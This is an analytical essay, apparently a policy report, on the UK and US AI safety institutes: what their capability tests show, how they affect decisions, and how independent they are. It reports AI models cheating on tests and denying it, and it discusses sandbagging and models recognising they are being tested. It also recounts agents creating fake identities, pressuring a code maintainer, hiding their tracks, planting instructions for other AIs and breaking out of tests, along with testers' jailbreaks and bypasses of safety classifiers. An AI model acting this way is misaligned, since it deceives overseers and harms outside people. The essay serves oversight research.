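If a model completes a task fairly, it can do that task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, and adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Zero Energy shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over at least one well-defined network without human help. Its 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since even a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of such a streak.

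A model's failure on a task proves much less than a success. AISI usually repeats each task 10 times. A model that could do something dangerous in 5% of attempts would fail all 10 about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a criminal who made 100 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. More time, a larger budget or a better scaffold might also turn a failure into a success, and AISI accepts that this could be true of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy.

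The most reassuring result, that a model can't do something dangerous, is the one the institutes' tests support least. But if testers use good tools, allow large budgets and still find that the model can't do even the early steps, it probably can't do the whole task. A near miss should worry them much more, especially if a better model will come out in a few months.

The choice of test also affects how capable a model appears. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, describes tests in which the model attacked current commercial software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, but never against a fully hardened target. Yet it succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. These results are compatible, since the way a network's parts fit together can make it vulnerable even if each product is secure.

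Predicting real-world harm from results on a laboratory task is harder still. Someone who has feasible instructions for producing a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI has tested some of this in internal studies, which found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because the most motivated novices used it more. These studies cannot show how many people want to start a pandemic or whether the police would catch them. An institute can estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but it needs intelligence agencies and other experts to estimate the risk.

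### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A success is only informative if the model completed the task as the testers intended. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI examined five frontier models on hacking tasks, that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds a flag by exploiting a mistake in the test has shown some ingenuity, but not necessarily the ability the testers wanted to measure. Testers therefore have to read transcripts as well as count flags. Reading them takes time, which is partly why AISI builds software to help.

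Models might also do worse on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid a dangerous ability this way could reach the public without the right safeguards. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It tried two detection methods, one based on a model's answers and written reasoning and the other on its internal activity. The second worked well on small models even when the tasks were difficult, but both became less accurate when a larger model worked on a complex task with tools. By December 2025 AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. This is only mildly reassuring, because the methods are least reliable where sandbagging would matter most.

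A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested, which models can sometimes do. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this might behave well in a test only because it has identified who is testing it.

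When a model recognises that it is being tested, this affects tests of behaviour much more than tests of ability. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But if it declines to deceive anyone during a test, that may be little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Premise 4 therefore holds fairly well for dangerous abilities and less well for conduct, and testers can't always make up for this by watching models in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

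### The incident of July 2026

The government announced the Trends Report with a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said that no models in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. About seven months later, a model in AISI's tests did show such behaviour.

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on an old cyber range and a new one to compare the ranges. It turned off the developers' filters against hacking and connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It separated the agents from its own systems but did little to limit what they did on the internet.

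According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

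The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

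AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The attack failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, not any technical barrier, had stopped them.

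AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the intended task. This can't fully explain the attacks, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with those models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

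### Did the agent know its targets were real?

If Mythos 5 thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation, the incident might show only that it was good at playing a hacker. AISI investigated this by replaying the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often (AISI, 2026).

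These replays make the innocent explanation less convincing. A person who sincerely mistook a real building for a film set would stop when told the truth. The model's belief looks more like an excuse, though its written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in one. This partly restores premise 4, because misconduct in a test is still informative.

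Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their good conduct is still hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. But in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

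### The pause and the restart

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and committed to three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that it had made all three and could restart most of its evaluation work:

- It tightened its controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify in each case. Open access had been standard in its cyber tests.
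- It introduced monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block an agent's actions.
- It changed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and added checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

The pause lasted about two months, and companies continued to release models during that time. The new controls may also make some tests less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is one reason to treat that result as a minimum. Safer tests can therefore be less informative, though I doubt many testers would go back to the open internet to make their tests more realistic.

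The incident is good evidence that testing can itself create risks. The earlier break-even calculation counted only delay against testing, but a test can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who used the project. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* presented the episode as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing, which seems fair. AISI described the test as controlled, but the agents' unsanctioned activity went unnoticed for three days after it began on 25 July.

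Other testers had similar problems, including OpenAI, whose agents broke out of an evaluation the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, which makes AISI's three days look fairly quick.

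AISI also deserves credit for how it handled the discovery. It published an account within a week of the alert, admitted its mistakes and told GitHub and other affected parties. AISI had to admit that it had lost track of its own agents, which makes it hard to believe that it was taking part in a publicity stunt for the developers' new models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected this. A better objection is that most of the public evidence comes from AISI and from Anthropic, whose model was responsible. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, which would be a stronger check than either organisation's account of itself.

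The set-up error in Zero Energy shows that AISI still makes mistakes. Some of the runs, at least those with GPT-6.2 Astra, probably took place after the October restart, when AISI had already added checks on its test designs. The error made a result harder to interpret, but it put no outsiders at risk because the agents had no internet access.

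## Whether test results change decisions

Premise 5 of the case for the institutes is that their findings change what companies and governments decide. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and companies have repaired many of them. Cases in which an institute's finding changed whether or when a company released a model are much harder to find.

### From a finding to less harm

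For a test to reduce harm through a company, the institute has to find a flaw and tell the company about it. The company has to fix the flaw or hold the model back, and this has to prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred. Any of these steps can fail. Under the US scheme of June 2026, for example, a developer might never hear about a flaw the government has found. A company might also decide that a flaw is too minor to fix, or fix it while attackers move on to another that works just as well.

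Whether a repair prompted by an institute prevents harm depends on what the company would have done without the institute. Suppose AISI finds a way to make a model give advice on growing a virus, and the company repairs the safeguard the same day. The company's own team would have found and repaired the same flaw a week later. The difference AISI made then depends mostly on when the model is released.

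Let R be the day of release, I the day of the repair that follows AISI's report, and C the day on which the company would have made the repair without AISI. If C is later than I, AISI spares the public this many days of exposure to the flaw:

max(C, R) − max(I, R)

In the table, I is day 0 and the other numbers are invented.

| Release (R) | Repair without AISI (C) | Days of exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|
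| Day 30 | Day 7 | 0 |
| Day 3 | Day 7 | 4 |
| Before day 0 | Day 7 | 7 |
| Day 30 | Never, and the company retires the model on day 210 | 180 |

If release is a month away and the company would have found the flaw within days, AISI's discovery prevents no harm, though it may save the company some trouble. But a flaw that the company would never have found could stay open for as long as the model is in use. A few flaws of this kind probably matter more than dozens that the company would have caught within days, so the number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of an institute's effect. How long a flaw stays open is also only a rough measure of harm, because an attacker may need just one afternoon, and in most weeks nobody may try to exploit it.

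An institute can also affect how much a company tests its own models. A company that expects AISI to examine its safeguards may test them harder beforehand. If it does, AISI will find fewer flaws and look less useful than it is. Or the company may leave some of the testing to AISI, which will then find flaws the company would otherwise have found itself.

### What companies have repaired

The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The AI Security Institute published the Sonnet results on 19 November, about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, about two weeks after release. This account of the tests comes from the institutes themselves, and they did not announce any repair or change of plan as a result. The tests mainly showed that two governments could examine a commercial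 model together.

Much better evidence comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two software flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found these flaws after the release.

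From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, met with OpenAI's engineers about once a week, and wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by enforcing its policies better or retraining the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar repairs. Government testers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is probably more useful than many individual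 patches. Anthropic does not say which institute found which flaw.

Nearly all of these details come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's own announcement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, mostly refers readers to the companies' posts. Both companies benefit from good relations with governments, so they had reason to praise the testers. But they admitted to specific and rather embarrassing flaws, so the repairs are very likely real. A company is less likely to publish the flaws it decided not to fix.

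AISI and the British government make broader claims with less detail. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that companies had fixed "a large number" of the vulnerabilities AISI found before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are outsiders, also credit AISI with dozens of such discoveries, but they cite the annual accounts of AISI's own department, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

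In those accounts (DSIT, 2026), the permanent secretary's summary of AISI's year mentions the models it tested, its staff, its access agreements and its software, but not repairs. The department's only indicator for its goal of "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who report potentially harmful experiences online, which might not change even if AISI did its job perfectly.

Developers also credit outside testers in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it used test results from several outside groups, including government organisations, in its risk assessment. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic cites tests by the private evaluator METR as consistent with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Results that agree with a company's existing view can make its conclusion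 more credible, but they probably don't change many decisions.

### Would the companies have found the flaws anyway?

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent exposed a weakness that OpenAI might well have missed for some time. Even CAISI's experts at first dismissed the two software flaws involved, and the attack required knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI. OpenAI says that, in general, outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss.

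But other outsiders also look for flaws. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* relays a report that the security firm Radware had found a way to steal email data through another of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI patched that same September. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes 110 attack submissions by people testing ChatGPT Agent, and new safeguards that OpenAI introduced because of such testing. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards. Without the institutes, these other testers would have made some of the same discoveries. The institutes probably add most in areas such as biological weapons, where few private researchers have the expertise or permission to investigate.

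The link between repairs and reduced harm is the weakest. AISI had advantages that no criminal would have, such as seeing the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans users for repeated attacks. OpenAI notes that these conditions let AISI find failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Some of the repairs may therefore have fixed flaws that nobody would have exploited.

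However, OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. This is decent evidence that misuse became harder, but neither company has shown that a repair stopped an actual attack.

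### Delayed releases

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's work "helps companies make risk‑aware deployment decisions". Developers delayed or restricted several models in 2026, but no developer appears to have publicly named an institute's finding as the reason.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Thomas Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. On the day OpenAI announced the delay, AISI published its finding about unsanctioned attacks by the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The finding is close enough to OpenAI's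 stated concern that AISI may have had some influence on the decision. But OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, so it already had reason to worry.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to build safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. It also limited its own employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described new arrangements for two nonprofits, METR and SecureBio, and a consultancy, Accenture, to test models from inside the company. Private evaluators may therefore now have better access than AISI or CAISI.

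The US government has changed some releases. Its export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and its request limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) adds that the government helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. It is unclear whether a CAISI test contributed to any of these decisions, because officials could have acted on the companies' own results or on intelligence reports.

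Premise 5 is therefore well supported for repairs, but it remains unproven for releases. The lack of known cases of changed release decisions is only limited evidence against it, because a developer that repairs a flaw in time doesn't need to delay the release, and companies may prefer to present a delay as their own idea. But if an institute had often changed major release decisions, at least one example would probably be known by now.

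### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public is the most prominent restricted release so far. According to the system card, early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

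By this account, Anthropic made the decision itself, based on its own tests. No law required it, and Anthropic says its internal safety policy did not either. The card does not name the government organisations that tested the model or give the dates of their reports. Their findings may have strengthened Anthropic's view, but the company would almost certainly have restricted the model without them.

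The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes AISI's task as establishing whether the model was a step change in hacking ability. AISI could answer this better than most because it had run similar tests on earlier models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic's announcement, largely confirmed the company's claim. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

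This was useful even though it came too late to affect the decision. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power, so outsiders had good reason to want a second opinion. AISI probably made governments and businesses take the warning more seriously than they otherwise would have. Some people didn't need persuading. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, posted on the day of the announcement, independent software developer Willison (2026) already thought the restriction was necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

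Anthropic later widened the programme. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. So a private company was choosing which of the world's critical organisations could use the model to find their own weaknesses first, and AISI had no formal say.

### Effects that do not depend on developers

An institute can also reduce harm without changing any model. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also published guidance for defenders with the National Cyber Security Centre. Security experts had given the same sound advice for years, but AISI gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner.

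Narayan says AISI also shares its insights with other government departments to help them manage risks to critical infrastructure, and AISI's Beaumont describes exercises and briefings with national security officials. Neither names a decision that changed as a result. Some of this work is secret, so the public may never learn whether it has produced good results.

The evidence for AISI's software is stronger because users can say what they would have done without it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research tried AISI's testing software, Inspect, for three months and then abandoned its own. Apollo said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. AISI fairly clearly saved Apollo, at least, some months of engineering, but how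 much that reduces the risk from AI is a separate question.

AISI also supports research through the Alignment Project, a group of funders that will distribute up to £27 million. It announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Some of the researchers would probably have found other funding, though perhaps not for the same work.

### The problem of false reassurance

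Some critics argue that testing can be worse than no testing when the testers cannot block a release. If a company will release its model whatever they find, their involvement may only make the release look approved. Customers may then use the model less carefully, and politicians may feel less need to pass a law.

AISI has tried to prevent people from mistaking its tests for proof that a model is safe. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses a model's safety. A week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the card with a similar warning about its own tests, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

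Few customers read such disclaimers, however, and the companies have reasons to encourage a more favourable impression. OpenAI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the two institutes. If, to use invented numbers, testing made each use of a model 10% less risky but the reassurance increased use by 15%, total expected harm would rise by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). The extra use would also bring benefits, so the public might still gain overall.

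Many supporters of the institutes count greater public trust in AI as a benefit of testing, which makes it hard for them to also claim that no one mistakes AISI's tests for approval. Nobody seems to have measured how customers interpret the tests.

The best reply is that early knowledge helps defenders even when it does not change the release. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. It had already confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities in April, so a hospital or bank could infer from the July figures that anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities by the end of the year. A veto over Anthropic's release would not have stopped those open models, but a few months' warning gives an organisation time to replace old software.

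This reply works well for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems, but less well for biological weapons, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus in a few months. It also requires the institute to tell defenders what it has found. A classified result may help a government protect its own networks, but it won't persuade a hospital to spend money on security.

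### How to measure the effect

The obvious study would compare models an institute tested before release with models it did not test. Independent testers could spend a fixed number of hours attacking each model after release, without knowing which group it belonged to, and count the serious flaws that remained.

Such a study would need far too many models. Suppose 60% of untested models and 40% of tested ones had a serious flaw that the testers could find, a large effect. The study would need about 97 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. AISI had tested just over 30 in total by the end of 2025. It also concentrates on the most capable models from companies that cooperate, and those companies may have better safeguards anyway.

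The interruption to AISI's access in September 2026 is of limited use as a natural experiment because it lasted only weeks and affected few models. Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not see before launch, still had American testers, so comparing it with models AISI did see would at best show what AISI added to their work.

Studying individual flaws would be more practical. Companies could record whether they already knew about each flaw when the institute reported it. That would be easy, but it would not reveal which flaws they were about to find. To learn that, an institute could report a random half of its less serious findings immediately and the rest two weeks later. It would report all of them well before release, so the public would face no extra risk. The share of delayed flaws that the company repaired in the meantime would estimate how often its own team would have found and repaired such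 flaws within two weeks.

If the company repaired 15 of 30 delayed flaws, the estimate would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. This would be imprecise but much better than the current evidence. The company would have to agree to the experiment, and knowing about it might lead the company to search harder than usual. The trial would have to exclude the most serious flaws, which matter most.

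Neither kind of study would show how much harm the repairs prevented. Companies could get some idea from their own monitoring by counting how many users still try a blocked attack. OpenAI already scans all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic for dangerous biological content, according to VentureBeat. If nobody tried a blocked attack for months, the repair probably prevented little harm in that time. But for an attack that could help someone start a pandemic, even one attempt in several years would matter.

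## Independence from companies and from governments

A company that dislikes an AI safety institute's findings can stop giving it access to models, and a government can replace the institute's director or forbid it to publish. Premise 6 of the case for the institutes is that neither kind of pressure affects their judgement. An institute could resist one and give way to the other, so independence from companies and independence from governments need separate evidence.

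### What independence requires

An institute's independence depends largely on its mandate, its funding, its leaders' job security, its freedom to publish and its staff's ties to industry.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its mandate? | Ministers, without a statute of its own | The commerce secretary and the president |
| Who pays? | The UK government | The US government, through NIST |
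| Who can dismiss its leaders? | Senior officials who answer to ministers | The Commerce Department |
| Who controls what it publishes? | AISI and the government, within agreements with developers | The administration, within agreements with developers |
| Where do its staff come from and go? | Universities, AI companies and other parts of government | Much the same |

Companies do not fund these institutes or appoint their leaders, so any influence companies have must come mainly through the models and information they share and the jobs they offer. Governments control nearly everything else, including the institutes' budgets and leadership.

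A body can be part of the state and still be independent. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility is funded by the Treasury, yet it publishes forecasts that can force a chancellor to abandon plans. An act of Parliament gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to dismiss its leaders. Neither AISI nor CAISI has similar protection.

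### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep out their competitors or hold up prices. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so only the companies organise. As evidence, Stigler showed that American states in the 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks were less of a competitive threat to railways.

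Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, refined the theory in 1976. Because an industry's customers vote too, a politician who wants votes will usually give the industry only part of what it asks for, so capture is a matter of degree.

Stigler had money and votes in mind, but officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without gaining anything from it. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture and argued that it helped explain weak financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Regulators met bankers constantly, respected them and saw them as people like themselves. Capture can also come from relying on the industry for information, as the US aviation regulator did when it left Boeing to check its own designs.

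These kinds of capture would affect an institute differently. A financially captured institute would probably soften its findings about particular companies. One that shared the developers' outlook could publish honest and harsh findings, but it would tend to neglect the risks that developers neglect. One that relied too much on information from developers would miss whatever they did not show it.

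### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute advertises that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, agreed in 2023 to sell his personal stakes in companies building advanced AI models. At the US AI Safety Institute, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety after leading a safety team at OpenAI. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

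Research on other agencies suggests that officials who later move to the private sector can be either more lenient or stricter while in office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. Testing AI models looks somewhat more like the lawyers' work, because a researcher who finds an ingenious way past a company's safeguards becomes more attractive to that company and its rivals.

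An institute that refused to hire from companies would struggle to find people who know how to test frontier models. Some people move to government because they worry about what their former employers are building. I am more concerned about a shared outlook than about favours to former employers. People who have spent years in the same few companies may share assumptions about which risks are serious without noticing it.

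### Research agreements

AISI also does research with the companies it tests. Its homepage lists an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind, agreed in December 2025. Under the partnership, the company shares models, data and ideas, and the two publish some work together. AISI can learn things from such research that it could not learn from a finished model. But joint authors normally have to agree on what they write, so a joint paper is weaker evidence of independence than a report AISI writes alone.

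Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund the Alignment Project, the research fund that AISI runs. The money goes to outside researchers and is small compared with AISI's own budget, so it gives the companies little influence over AISI's tests. AISI should still explain why it runs a fund that takes money from companies whose models it tests.

The government's dealings with the companies probably create more pressure. In 2025 the department that then housed AISI signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly about using their products in public services. The agreement with OpenAI also covered possible investment in Britain. Ministers who want a company's cooperation have a reason to prefer an institute that says little in public, even if the company never asks for this.

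CAISI's official duties create this conflict. NIST calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research. The Commerce Department says CAISI must also resist foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. An official with those duties may hesitate to publish a finding that would give a foreign regulator a reason to act.

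### From safety to security in Britain

The UK government founded AISI in 2023 with a broad remit that included harm to society as well as misuse and loss of control. A February 2024 account of its methods included examples of bias in models. But AISI's first published results on particular models, that May, covered only dangerous abilities and safeguards, so in practice it was already mostly a security institute.

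Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. According to the announcement, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion unless the institute had been doing very little on either subject.

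After the renaming, AISI published broader work than the announcement suggested. In December 2025 *Science* published a large AISI study of how AI models persuade people. It found that training could make models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, but also reduced their accuracy. The same month AISI reported that nearly 10% of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. The persuasion research probably began before the renaming, so it doesn't show what AISI would have started afterwards. But the new agreement with Google DeepMind included research on AI's social and emotional effects.

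### Two new names in the United States

The US institute began under President Biden. It drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of models, helped with work on detecting AI-generated images and tested American models with AISI. It had also turned towards national security before Donald Trump returned to office, setting up a taskforce in November 2024 with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to study threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

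The institute narrowly avoided major cuts in early 2025 by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), which also reported that members of both parties considered the institute important. Less than a week later, on 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name that omitted the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

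Lutnick said that governments had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet CAISI's new duties were largely about security. It was to assess American and foreign models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation described these duties as the same core mission under a new name.

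The published model tests did change. The US institute's joint reports with AISI in late 2024 examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's best-known reports, from September 2025 and May 2026, examined models from China's DeepSeek. The 2025 report also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, so CAISI was still testing for political content, though of a different kind.

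In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organisations that worked with the institute. The National (2026) reported that the group would "continue some of its previous work" and was looking for new members.

The latest change had even less to do with the institute's work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era. CAISI took its present name in October. Its mandate opens as it did in 2025, except with "SI" in place of "AI". Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

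NIST's recent publications show similar continuity with the centre's earlier work. Since the order, the centre has issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The change of vocabulary is harmless in itself, but a technical body that has to use the president's preferred word for its subject is not free of politics.

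### Sharper threats or narrower politics?

Defenders of the changes can say that both institutes followed the evidence. AISI found rapid progress in hacking and biology, and an institute with limited staff has to choose what to work on. Britain already has regulators for data protection and equality that can deal with a biased hiring system, but it had nobody else who could test whether a model can take over a company's network. The move towards security also began before the politicians changed the names, as the US taskforce of 2024 and AISI's early tests show.

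Critics can reply that this explains why the institutes did more on security, but not why ministers excluded bias by name. Neither government published an assessment showing that bias mattered less than before. The timing also looks political. Three days before Kyle's speech, Britain and the United States declined to sign an international statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration was attacking work on bias as censorship. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had told its outside partners to drop references to AI safety and fairness and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

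I think both readings are partly right. The British change mostly matched what AISI was already doing, and ruled out a subject it had done little work on. The American change in 2025 went further because it also gave a testing body the job of promoting and defending the industry. Whatever the motive, anyone who wants an institute to study discrimination has lost something in both countries.

### Control over what CAISI publishes

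The most serious loss of independence came between the two times the American institute was renamed. A week after the June 2026 order on testing, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a detailed report on how a model hacks could help attackers. But Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, criticized the order in the *CAISI Letter* (2026). He accepted the need for the National Security Agency's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the reports on DeepSeek for warning businesses away from unsafe models.

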